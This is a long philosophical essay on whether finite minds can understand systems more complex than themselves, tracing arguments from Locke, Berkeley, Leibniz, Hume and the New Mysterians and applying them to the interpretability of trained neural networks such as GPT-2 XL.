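# Can finite minds understand systems more complex than themselves? From Locke to opaque machine-learning models

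## What it would mean to understand a system more complex than oneself

Whether a finite mind can understand a system more complex than itself is a question in the theory of knowledge, which studies what people can know and how. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that our faculties limit what we can know. In the twentieth, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no mind could explain in full detail a system as complex as itself. Both were thinking of nature and the human mind. The question now also applies to large artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that people produce by training them on examples rather than by writing out the steps they follow. Chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers all run on such networks.

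Someone who studies a trained network can read or change any number in it, run the program again and repeat the experiment exactly. A meteorologist, by contrast, has no readings from most of the atmosphere, and a neuroscientist can record only a small share of the cells in a brain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the network researcher to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Yet nobody can fully explain how a large network gets from a question to an answer, even if most of its single units turn out to be readable, as Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Such a system is usually called a black box. In the Harvard Gazette's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, Thomas Fel, who studies image models, prefers "glass box" because people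 can see all the numbers inside but do not yet know what they mean.

### How people build and train a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small piece of arithmetic named after the brain cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, also called a parameter, and adds up the results. If a neuron receives 2 and 4, and its weights for them are 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. Most networks then apply a simple rule, such as turning every negative sum into zero, which would leave 0.6 unchanged. The neuron passes the resulting number, called its activation, on to neurons further along. Activations vary with the input, but the weights stay fixed once training is over.

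None of this is hard to follow except that it happens so many times. GPT-2 XL, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights and, by the count in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, 307,200 neurons. It is small by the standards of 2026.

Nobody chooses the weights, which usually start as random numbers. In training, the program takes in a stretch of text, gives a probability to each word that might come next, and compares these probabilities with the word that actually does. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a slight change would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this an enormous number of times with new stretches of text. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and according to OpenAI's *Better Language Models*,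 its only task was to predict the next word. The finished model could summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent, though nobody had trained it separately for any of these. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training, and the particular behaviours come out of the process. This is why people in the field like to say that networks are grown, not built.

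### Four things that people call understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone understands a network often have different kinds of understanding in mind. These are easier to distinguish in a simpler system, such as a pendulum clock.

A *complete description* is a record of every part of a system and every rule by which the parts act, whether or not anyone can make sense of it. For the clock, it would list every wheel, tooth and spring, with all the measurements and the laws of mechanics. For GPT-2 XL, it is a file that anyone can download, plus the code that runs it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this situation. They have the full set of weights and operations and can compute any quantity inside the network, but neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

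A person can *predict* a system's behaviour without any description of how it works. Someone who has watched a clock for a month may know that it loses two minutes a day, and can say what it will show next Tuesday without opening the case. With a network it is even easier to run it and look, but that gives the right answer for one input and doesn't help the person predict the next. A good record of prediction doesn't reveal what goes on inside, either. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many different procedures can carry out the same task. Two pupils may both give every product up to 12 × 12 correctly, one because she has learnt the table by heart and the other because he can multiply. A teacher who has only set sums from the table can predict both pupils' answers perfectly without knowing which of them will manage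 13 × 14. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a similar gap in how people treat a network's own answers. Taken purely from outside, these resemble an oracle's prophecies, which a listener can believe only on grounds such as the oracle's past success.

To *grasp* a system is to see how its parts produce its behaviour, well enough to answer new questions about it. Someone who grasps the clock sees that each swing of the pendulum lets one tooth of a wheel escape, and that a longer pendulum swings more slowly. So she can say that the clock will lose time in a hot summer, when the metal rod expands, even if she has only ever seen it in winter. Grasp comes in degrees, and a person may have it for one corner of a system and not for the rest. Networks add a difficulty that clocks do not have, because the parts listed in the file may be the wrong ones to look at. Williams and colleagues observe that neurons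 and weights often fail to match any meaningful job, so researchers look for groupings of them that do. (Cammarata disputes this as far as neurons are concerned.)

Lastly, a person may know *how the system came to be*. People know this well for neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. They rate this knowledge highly, with some reason, because anyone who has the code can alter it to produce networks for new problems, whereas the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform. But the same code can produce a network that sorts cats or one that sorts tumours, so it cannot by itself explain how a network does either. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* offers steam engines as a precedent,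 since people ran them long before thermodynamics explained how they worked. A 2015 neuroscience paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, had already described an artificial network for which researchers know all the connections, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, yet it is still unclear what a statement of understanding would look like.

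People already have a trained network's complete description and history, and they can get predictions by running it. They mostly lack grasp, and the dispute about finite minds is chiefly about whether they could ever have it.

### Three measures of "more complex"

The other half of the question, "more complex than oneself", is also unclear. One can measure complexity by counting a system's parts or the states it could be in, and the two counts can disagree. A million lamps on a single switch have only two states, all on or all off, while three hundred lamps with a switch each have 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Yet one sentence is enough to explain either arrangement to a child, so a large count does not by itself make a system hard to understand.

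Both are easy because they score low on a third measure, *description length*, which is the size of the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the three people who arrived at it independently in the 1960s, and write it K(x) for an object x. An object is compressible if that shortest program is much shorter than the object itself. A number that consists of the digit 7 repeated a million times has a million parts and is one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, but its description length is tiny, because "print 7 a million times" is a complete program for it. A string of a million digits from throws of a fair ten-sided die has the same number of parts and is one of the same number of possible strings, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it.

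Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use a counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory* to show that most possible objects are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits (ones and zeros), but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. The fraction of strings with a program that short is therefore less than 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the string's length. This does not show that most objects people care about are incompressible, because those objects were not generated at random.

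The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, because a translator of fixed size can run programs written in one language in another. A more serious limitation is that no general method can compute K(x). Finding a short program proves that an object is compressible, but failing to find one shows little, because even a method that keeps finding shorter descriptions gives no sign when it has reached the shortest. For example, the digits of π look random, but a short program can print them indefinitely.

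For networks, this means that the number of weights is a poor guide to description length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a case known as grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, shows no visible progress for a long time, and then quite suddenly begins to get new examples right. Estimates of the network's description length typically fall at that point, although the number of weights does not change.

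Even description length is not quite the right measure, for two reasons. First, it concerns exact reproduction, while someone trying to understand a thing may be happy to leave out much of it. A crackling recording of a simple tune has a long exact description, nearly all of which describes the crackle. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to split an object's shortest description into a structural part and a random part, and a listener wants the structural part, which here is the tune. How the contents of a large network divide between the two is an open question. Second, short descriptions can be useless to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression but add that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file.

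### How long it would take to read a network

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, while GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of a much simpler kind. By this measure, the network is not more complex than the people trying to understand it. The mismatch is between the size of the network and how little a person can take in at a time.

A person reading one weight a second without sleep would take about 47 years to read the 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL, or more than 140 years at eight hours a day. A model with a trillion weights would take about 31,700 years without sleep, and Cammarata's essay covers models of that class and larger, such as Kimi K3. One weight a second is a fair pace, since a weight commonly takes up 16 or 32 bits in a file and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the speed of human reading as 28 to 45 bits a second, above which comprehension suffers.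 A survey by Zheng and Meister, summarised in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), gives a lower figure of about 10 bits a second for the information people actually use in a task. Others contest that figure, which would make these reading times up to about three times longer.

No single person can look even once at every part of a large network. Looking would also be the easiest part, because a weight means nothing apart from the others, and a reader of GPT-2 XL would have to remember weights she had read decades earlier. Dividing the work does not obviously help. A thousand people could read all of GPT-2 XL's weights in under three weeks, but none of them would have read more than a thousandth of the total.

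But the calculation doesn't show whether a shorter account exists. Reading out a million sevens at one a second takes eleven and a half days, but saying "seven, a million times" takes about two seconds. The 47 years matter much only if the network has no such shortcut, not even an account that fills a few books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad, human-like abilities will prove hard or impossible to compress, but they leave open whether a compact account may yet be found, is impossible, or exists but is intelligible only to minds better than ours.

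Writers on the subject have taken four main positions. Locke and some later philosophers hold that human faculties determine which ideas people can form, so the truth about some things may lie beyond any human mind. Hayek and those who think large neural networks are incompressible hold that a system can be so complex that no full account of it would fit in a mind of limited size. Optimists hold that people can in principle understand anything intelligible, given time and tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version for neural networks, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases. Some philosophers of science hold that people understand complicated things through simpler models, some of them deliberately false in places, and can therefore understand a system without holding the whole of it in mind.

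## Locke's argument from the limits of our faculties, and his critics

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) makes the classic case that our faculties limit what we can understand. By his own account, the book began when five or six friends met in his rooms to discuss a quite different subject and soon got stuck. Locke suggested that before going on they should find out which subjects their minds were fit to deal with.

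Locke compares inquiring into the limits of our understanding to a sailor's learning the length of his sounding line. The line will not reach the bottom of the deepest sea, but a sailor who knows its length knows where he can rely on it to avoid shoals. Likewise, people who know how far their understanding reaches can stop arguing over questions beyond it without giving up on the rest.

### The argument in steps

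Locke uses the word "idea" for whatever a person has in mind when thinking, such as whiteness, an elephant or an army. His argument starts in Book II and ends in Book IV, which Project Gutenberg publishes in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*.

1. All our ideas come either from sensation, which gives us ideas such as yellow and hot, or from reflection, by which we notice our own thinking, doubting and willing. We can combine these ideas, but we cannot make up a new simple one.
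2. To know something is to perceive that ideas agree or disagree, as when someone sees that the angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles. So nobody's knowledge can reach further than their ideas.
3. The qualities of a body depend on the size, shape and motion of its smallest parts. Our senses are too dull to detect these parts, so we have no ideas of them in particular.
4. Even if we could detect them, we would see no necessary connection between their motions and the colours, tastes and sounds that they produce in us.
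5. We therefore cannot have a science of bodies, by which Locke means general knowledge as certain as geometry. We have to depend on experience, which gives us only probability.

Locke uses the famous clock at Strasbourg to show how little we know of the inner workings of things. A countryman sees the hand move and hears the hour strike, while someone who knows the springs and wheels inside has an altogether different idea of the same clock. Locke thinks our ideas of a plant or a lump of gold are even further from their inner workings than the countryman's idea is from the clock's. He calls the inner constitution of a thing its real essence, and the list of qualities by which we recognise and name it the nominal essence. The nominal essence of gold includes its yellow colour, its weight, and its ability to melt, bend under the hammer and survive fire. We have always found these five qualities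 together, but nobody can deduce any one of them from the other four.

A watchmaker can say, without trying it, that a scrap of paper laid on the balance will stop a watch. Locke thinks that someone who knew the particles of rhubarb, hemlock, opium and the human body as well as a watchmaker knows a watch could predict that rhubarb will purge a man, hemlock will kill him and opium will put him to sleep.

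Locke is less hopeful about explaining how particles produce experience. He can conceive how one moving body pushes another, but not how any size, shape or motion of particles could produce the sensation of yellow or a sweet taste. He calls this part of our ignorance "more incurable", because knowing the particles would not reduce it.

Locke names three causes of ignorance: a lack of ideas, a lack of any discoverable connection between them, and a failure to trace the connections that are discoverable. The third is why many people do not know mathematical truths that they are able to learn. Locke attributes this failure to lack of effort and careless use of words, and he says explicitly that our faculties are not the cause.

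We lack some ideas only because the things are too far away or too small to perceive, while others might require senses we do not have. Locke thinks that if we denied that other creatures could have ideas closed to us, we would be arguing as badly as a blind man who insisted that there was no such thing as sight. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky have defended modern versions of this view.

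Later science has supported some of these steps better than others. Locke was wrong to call our ignorance of small parts incurable. Chemists now know the structure of morphine, the main active substance in opium, and biologists know the receptors on nerve cells to which it binds. Scientists learned this without sharper senses, by building instruments and reasoning from what they could observe to what they could not. But they cannot yet predict everything a new compound will do from its structure alone, as a watchmaker could predict how a watch will run from its parts, so drug companies still have to test compounds on people. Philosophers also still argue about how moving particles could give rise to the look of yellow.

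Locke's standard for knowledge is also very high, since even the highest probability does not meet it. Someone satisfied with well-tested, probable explanations could accept most of his argument and still think that people understand gold quite well.

### Why Locke was content

Locke doubted that sharper senses would do us much good. He knew from microscopes that blood, which looks red all over, consists of a few red globules in a clear liquid. He imagined a man with "microscopical eyes", thousands of times sharper than the best microscope. This man would come closer to seeing the inner texture of things, but he would live in a different world from everyone else and could hardly discuss what he saw with them. He might not be able to bear daylight, and he would see only a tiny part of any object at once. Looking at a clock, he could see how the particles of the spring are arranged and why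 it is elastic, but he could not tell the time because he could not see the hand and the numerals together. Locke guessed that some spirits may have a great advantage over us because they can reshape their organs to suit what they want to examine.

This man sees well, but seeing the smallest parts prevents him from seeing the whole, and he cannot switch between the two.

In the same passage Locke says that a perfect knowledge of things "perhaps is not in the comprehension of any finite being". This is the closest he comes to saying that all finite minds, not just human ones, have limits. He gives no argument for the claim.

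None of this troubles Locke, because he believes God has fitted our faculties to our needs. They are good enough to provide for the conveniences of life and to teach us about our Maker and our duties. Locke has no patience with a servant who will not work by candlelight because he wants sunshine, or with a man who sits still and perishes because he has no wings.

Locke's argument rests partly on religious faith and partly on a practical claim that anyone can check, that people can get by without knowing the hidden parts of things. The plague that killed tens of thousands of people in London when Locke was in his thirties counts against that claim. Its cause was a bacterium too small for the naked eye, which nobody identified until 1894, and knowing about it would have done a great deal for what Locke called the "conveniences of life."

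### Berkeley's reply

Twenty years after Locke's *Essay*, the Irish philosopher George Berkeley reported the case for limited faculties in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), without naming anyone who held it. He writes that people say nature gave us few faculties, and meant them for the support and comfort of life, not for seeing into the inner essence of things. They also say that the human mind, being finite, cannot comprehend the infinite, and so is bound to fall into contradictions when it thinks about anything infinite.

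The remark about the comforts of life could have come from Locke. The argument from infinity is different and weaker. A finite mind cannot go through infinitely many things one by one, but it often doesn't need to. Euclid proved in a few lines that there are more prime numbers than any finite list contains. The argument also applies only to infinite things, and a brain or a neural network is finite, however large.

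Berkeley suspects that the fault lies in how we use our faculties, and he gives two reasons. The theological one is that God would not have given people a strong desire for knowledge and then put that knowledge out of their reach, since Providence usually supplies the means to satisfy the appetites it creates. This will convince only people who already believe in such a Providence, and even they can resist it, because "usually" allows exceptions and most people strongly want some things they will never have. Locke believed in an equally generous God, but concluded that God had given us enough for our needs and no more.

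Berkeley's other argument does not rely on theology. He argues that correct reasoning from true principles cannot end in a contradiction, so philosophers who reach one have either reasoned badly or started from something false. In his words, "we have first raised a dust and then complain we cannot see". He concludes that they should look for the mistake before they blame the human mind.

Berkeley blames the mind's apparent weakness mainly on Locke's doctrine that people think in general terms by forming abstract ideas. Locke had described the general idea of a triangle as neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once", and took our need for such ideas as a sign of our imperfection. Berkeley's *Principles* argues that nobody has such an idea or needs one. A geometer draws one particular triangle to stand for all the others, and the proof holds for them too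 as long as it doesn't use the details in which they differ. If Berkeley is right, Locke's evidence of our imperfection came only from a mistaken theory of how the mind works.

Berkeley's diagnosis works well for contradictions but much less well for ignorance. Someone who wondered in 1710 why opium causes sleep had not contradicted himself, and correcting his principles would not have told him about the receptors opium acts on. Berkeley is "inclined to think" that we have caused most, if not all, of the difficulties that have held philosophers up, but he doesn't claim that the diagnosis covers ignorance too.

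We can test the diagnosis in a particular case by finding the false principle, dropping it, and seeing whether the difficulty goes away. For neural networks, one candidate for the false principle is the assumption that single neurons are the right parts to explain, which Williams and colleagues doubt and Cammarata defends.

### Leibniz on what has no end

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke almost section by section in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which one speaker presents Locke's views and the other presents Leibniz's. According to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Leibniz's New Essays*, Leibniz had hoped Locke would reply, but Locke died at about the time Leibniz finished the book, and it was published about half a century after Leibniz's death.

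Leibniz rejects Locke's starting point. He argues that the senses give us only instances, and that no number of instances can prove that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always found that day turned into night within twenty-four hours, but the rule fails near the North Pole. Since people do know some necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, he concludes that the mind must contribute something itself. He compares the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules, though a sculptor must still work to expose it. In this sense, ideas such as being, unity and substance are in us from the start. He notes that Locke comes close to agreeing, because Locke accepts reflection as a source of ideas, and to reflect is to attend to what is already within us. On this view, we have all the distinct ideas we need to know bodies and minds, but we lack enough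 detailed information and senses sharp enough to sort it.

Leibniz also denies that the link between moving particles and the sensation of yellow is beyond all explanation. He argues that God does nothing arbitrarily, so the link must have a reason in the nature of things, and people can explain it in a general way even when they cannot work out the details. Leibniz compares working out the details to sorting a mountain of sand by the shapes of the grains. Nobody has the patience or strength to do it, but only its size makes it difficult.

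The argument here depends heavily on the premise about God, as Berkeley's did, but one can keep the comparison without it. We may fail to understand something because we cannot form the concepts it requires or because there is too much of it, and we may easily mistake the second problem for the first.

Locke had concluded that it was "lost labour" to seek a perfect science of bodies. Leibniz thought such pessimism about knowledge did harm. He recalled that Aristotelian philosophers had once thought nobody should even try to explain the rainbow clearly, but later work had proved them wrong. He blamed the same attitude among able and eminent people for holding back medicine.

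Yet Leibniz set a limit of his own that is in one way stricter than Locke's. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he holds that living bodies are machines down to their smallest parts. Fragments of a brass wheel's tooth are only brass and show nothing of the wheel's purpose, but every piece of a living body is itself a machine made of smaller machines, and so on to infinity. To explain any event completely, even his own writing of that page, he would have to trace its causes through endless detail. Because this analysis has no last step, a finite mind could not complete it even with the patience and sharper senses that would help with the mountain of sand.

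Biologists have followed living bodies down to molecules without finding an endless series of machines made of smaller machines. A water molecule, for example, is not such a machine. If the series does end, the obstacle to understanding a living body is once again its size.

In his best-known passage about machines, from the same work, Leibniz imagines a machine that can think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk inside as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing to explain a perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, the passage is meant to show that material things such as machines and brains cannot have mental states.

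Leibniz's story of the mill best supports a modest point, that a person can watch every part at work and still not understand the whole. A visitor inside an enormous clock, for example, might see only wheels turning one another and miss that the clock tells the time. Leibniz could answer that this visitor would work it out after enough study, whereas no amount of study would lead anyone from pushing parts to a perception. But that is the gap Locke saw between particles and the sensation of yellow, and the story illustrates it without proving that nobody can close it.

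### A machine with nothing hidden

David Hume was more pessimistic than either of them. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he thought that people could trace many events back to a few general causes, such as gravity, elasticity and the transfer of motion between bodies, but could not discover the "ultimate springs" behind those causes. He thought sharper senses would not help, because someone who watches one billiard ball hit another already has a clear view of the whole event and still sees only that the second ball moves after the first, not what makes it move.

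Locke, Leibniz and Hume were thinking mainly of nature, whose rules nobody had written and whose smallest parts nobody could see. People wrote the basic rules of a trained neural network and can read every number in it. Applying the old arguments to such a network is an inference none of the three could have drawn, but it tests Locke's account in a way he could not.

Locke's first cause of ignorance, the lack of ideas of a thing's inner parts, does not apply to GPT-2 XL. Anyone can look up its weights, while Locke thought that the particles of opium would stay hidden. The lack of a discoverable connection does not apply either, so long as the question is how the network gets from input to output and not whether it feels anything. Each step is simple arithmetic that a schoolchild could check. Hume's hidden springs are absent too, because the computation has no springs other than the rules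 of this arithmetic. Leibniz's endless analysis is unnecessary because a weight, like his fragment of brass, has no smaller machinery inside it.

Even so, a researcher who changes a few weights in a large network usually has to run it to find out what the change does, whereas the watchmaker knows in advance what the scrap of paper will do. Locke expected that seeing the parts would make such trials unnecessary.

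Locke thought that people failed at the remaining task, tracing connections, only because they did not apply themselves, but with a network the task may be too long for anyone. Just reading the weights of GPT-2 XL would take decades. Locke's account of proof helps explain why length matters. He holds that a person following a proof must see each link for himself and keep the whole chain in mind. He compares a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing dimmer each time, and admits that memory often fails in long deductions. He thinks that even Newton could not keep every step of his own proofs in view, and knew the results to be true because he remembered having once seen the connection. Nobody has gone even once through all the steps by which a large network produces an answer.

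Writing the steps down, or running them on a computer, solves only part of the problem. Locke valued written numerals because they spare the memory, but he pointed out that the marks don't help anyone perceive why the numbers agree. A computer running a network also spares the memory, and it makes no slips, but the person who reads the answer still doesn't see why it came out that way.

This counts against Locke's confidence that a view of the parts would be enough, though not decisively. He claimed only that we would know "several" of the operations of bodies without trial, and a watch has few enough parts for one person to know them all. It also does not show that our faculties prevent us from understanding large networks, which may be hard to understand only because they have so many parts. When a connection was too distant to see at once, Locke advised looking for intermediate ideas that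 would join the two ends. He declined to say how far people could get by this method, remarking that those who know no algebra cannot imagine the wonders it can do.

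## The modern claim that some truths are closed to human minds

Locke thought God had given people the faculties they need and no more. Since the 1970s several thinkers have defended a similar view in which evolution, rather than God, gave people their faculties. One of their opponents, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, calls them the "New Mysterians" in *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?* (2017).

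Noam Chomsky pioneered the modern claim in *Reflections on Language* (1975), where he divided the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. More time, better instruments or a cleverer colleague may be enough to solve a problem, but none of these would help with a mystery. Chomsky's reasons come partly from his work on language. He thinks children can learn a first language because their minds suit languages of a certain design, and that for the same reason they could not learn a language of a very different design. If people's talent for science works in the same way, whatever makes them good at physics may also make them unable to understand something else.

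Chomsky was cautious about what lies beyond the limit of human understanding. His best-known example is free will. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that Chomsky said only that free will might be a mystery, and that others exaggerated this suggestion into a scientific demonstration.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took up the idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and called it "epistemic boundedness". Colin McGinn called it cognitive closure and defined it exactly in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory.

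On this definition, a problem can be closed to some kinds of mind and not others, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to people. McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some minds could solve it and others could not, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. He also insists that a thing is not unreal or magical merely because a certain kind of mind cannot conceive it, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as visible light.

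### The argument from evolution and other animals

The general case for closure starts from biology. Natural selection produced both human and dog brains by favouring whatever helped the animal survive and breed. A dog cannot grasp what an electron is, however much it is trained. It would be remarkable luck if humans, alone among animals, had minds without such gaps.

McGinn adds an imaginary case that is in some ways a better example than the dog. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as Hume believed ours do. This mind could notice that the gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and wonder why. The explanation is that a gas consists of molecules, which move faster when the gas is hotter. But the mind has never perceived a molecule, so it could never think of one or find this ordinary answer. McGinn suspects that people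 are in the same position with some of their questions.

The philosopher Erhan Demircioglu accepts in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* (2016) that some truths could be closed to human minds. If the world exists independently of our ability to think about it, nothing guarantees that we can think about all of it. But we can't infer from this whether any features of the world actually are closed to us, or which ones. We can't infer it from evolution either. Natural selection did not prepare people for algebra or quantum mechanics any more than for the problem of consciousness, yet they have managed the first two.

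### Why McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness is closed to us

McGinn's main example is how a brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains this, and argues that people could look for this property in only two places.

People could look for the property that explains consciousness in two places, their own experience and the brain. Through introspection, a person learns what pain is like, but nothing about how the brain produces it. When people examine the brain, their senses show them only things that take up space, and McGinn thinks that nothing of that sort, however small or strange, would make the link intelligible. Scientists can go beyond what they perceive, as they did with molecules, but McGinn argues that they introduce new concepts only to explain what they have observed. Everything they observe in a brain is physical, so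 on his view they will explain it with physical concepts and never arrive at the property that explains consciousness.

McGinn offered a more general diagnosis in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993). Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry summarise it in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). He conjectures that people understand things only as simple elements that combine according to lawlike rules. We think of a wall as bricks, a molecule as atoms and a sentence as words. McGinn says that conscious states are not products of brain components in this way. In a later essay, *Mysterianism Revisited*, he names mechanism as the basic standard of what humans find intelligible.

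McGinn's conjecture does not depend on how big or complicated the brain is. He writes that "it is not the size of the problem but its type" that defeats us. He thinks the true theory of consciousness is probably simpler than the theory of how mammals reproduce, and that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would do no better if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. McGinn does not discuss neural networks, but his conjecture implies that GPT-2 XL is the kind of thing people should be best at understanding, because it consists entirely of simple elements that combine by fixed rules.

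Demircioglu identifies a weak point in McGinn's argument about consciousness. McGinn says we cannot perceive the crucial property because nothing spatial could explain consciousness. But dualists, who hold that the mind is a separate, non-spatial substance, say the same thing, and McGinn calls their theory supernatural for it. If that is a good reason to dismiss dualism, it is hard to see how his own non-spatial property can be an ordinary part of nature. McGinn also allows that people may be just capable of understanding parts of quantum theory and cosmology. People can apparently form concepts far removed from anything they perceive, and he needs a reason to think they could not go further.

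### Dennett's objections

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), Dennett reviewed a book of McGinn's essays and called its thesis embarrassing. He agreed that some things may in principle defy human understanding for ever, but objected that McGinn had reached a verdict on consciousness without looking at the new concepts scientists were developing to explain it.

Dennett's cleverest objection starts from Chomsky's and Fodor's own view that people can, in principle, understand every one of the infinitely many grammatical sentences of their language. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he asks the reader to imagine the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. One of those books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in fewer than 500 pages of short English sentences. An ordinary reader could understand each sentence, so Dennett asks why that reader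 couldn't understand the whole book.

One answer is that the best short statement might not be good. The same library holds the best 500-page account of how GPT-2 XL works, even if every account of that length is nearly useless. Dennett could drop the page limit. He says that nothing in biology supports the claim that no book "of any length, in any language" could explain free will to an intelligent being. But if books can be any length, some will be too long for anyone to finish.

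McGinn can also reply that people can read a sentence without having the concepts in it. Demircioglu reconstructs the argument behind this reply in *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*. To understand a theory fully, a person must grasp every concept in it. A theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would include the concept of that experience. People cannot have the experience, so they cannot grasp the concept or fully understand the theory. On this account, someone could parse every sentence of the book about bats and still not know what one of its words means.

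Dennett answers that McGinn simply assumes people cannot conceive what a bat experiences. Even if he is right about bats, McGinn's reply works best for concepts that depend on having had a certain experience. A book can teach a reader most other concepts she lacks, as physics textbooks do with "electron".

Dennett also attacks the comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he writes. People are baffled by consciousness, so their position is different. Dennett challenges McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could not understand the answer.

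Demircioglu replies in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016) that an animal's closure need not have anything to do with questions. Juraj Bevandić's undergraduate thesis, *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (2017), reports one of Demircioglu's examples, in which some animals are closed to redness because they are colour-blind, not because they fail to understand questions about it. If animals have gaps of this sort, people may have them too. This defends the analogy, but only for a narrow class of cases. Colour-blindness limits what an animal can perceive, and McGinn himself says that a limit on perception does not settle what a mind can conceive. Physicists, for example, understand ultraviolet light well even though nobody can see it.

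McGinn's one real example of a creature that can appreciate a problem without being able to formulate its solution is a human child. But children grow up, and Dennett is asking for a permanent case, which seems hard to supply. As far as anyone knows, other animals do not ask such questions, and to prove that humans could never understand the answer to one of their own questions, someone would already need to have the answer. The lack of an example is therefore weaker evidence against closure than Dennett suggests, but it also leaves McGinn without direct evidence for closure.

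In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), Dennett adds that comparing a human brain with a bird's or a dolphin's misses what is special about people, which is that language lets each person benefit from the thinking of a vast number of others. He believes this puts the burden of proof on those who expect human minds to have the same sort of limits as other animals' minds. McGinn would reply that if people all form concepts in the same way, they will all miss the same ones, however many people there are. This is a fair reply if McGinn is right about how people form concepts, but the history of physics gives some reason to doubt that he is.

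### Kriegel on questions and answers

Uriah Kriegel published a more radical objection in 2003, which Bevandić sets out in detail. If it is right, McGinn's position is incoherent. Someone can understand the question "What is John's weight?" without knowing the answer, but she must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer, even if a wrong one, and that "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that a question is defined by its possible answers, and that the same is true of problems and their solutions. On this view, a person who cannot conceive of anything that would solve the problem of consciousness has not fully identified the problem. McGinn could not then say both that people understand the problem and that its solution is inconceivable to them.

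Demircioglu answered Kriegel in *Human Cognitive Closure and Mysterianism* (2017). According to Bevandić, the reply is that a person who can count only to ten and knows only kilograms may still understand the question about John's weight, though most of the possible answers are beyond her. McGinn could even accept Kriegel's principle, since he has a rough idea of what a solution would look like. He says it would link the brain to consciousness as plainly as biologists now link the liver to bile. Or he could concede that people do not fully understand the problem. He already remarks on how hard it is to state, and closure would explain that difficulty.

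McGinn later made the related point in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (2021) that people can be in contact with a thing, and refer to it, without being able to know all its properties. A person who sees a bat in a cave can ask what its experience is like, and her question is about that experience even if she could never form a concept of the answer.

Kriegel's principle is plausible if understanding a question requires only a rough idea of what sort of thing would count as an answer, but that version is compatible with closure. It rules out closure only if understanding a question requires having all the concepts in the true answer. That requirement is too strong, because a five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue and understand the question without having all those concepts.

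Bevandić suspects that people are only "conceptually closed" to the solution, meaning that they lack the concepts at present but may get them from progress in another field. He compares the problem to the nature of light, which seemed irreducible to anything physical until electromagnetic theory explained it. But a temporary lack of concepts feels the same as a permanent one, so McGinn's readers cannot tell from their own bafflement which they have.

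### Two ways of being closed

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn has confused two meanings of "understand". In one sense, people understand a thing when they have a true and connected account of it. In the other, they understand a theory when it makes intuitive sense to them, even if it is false, like Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy.

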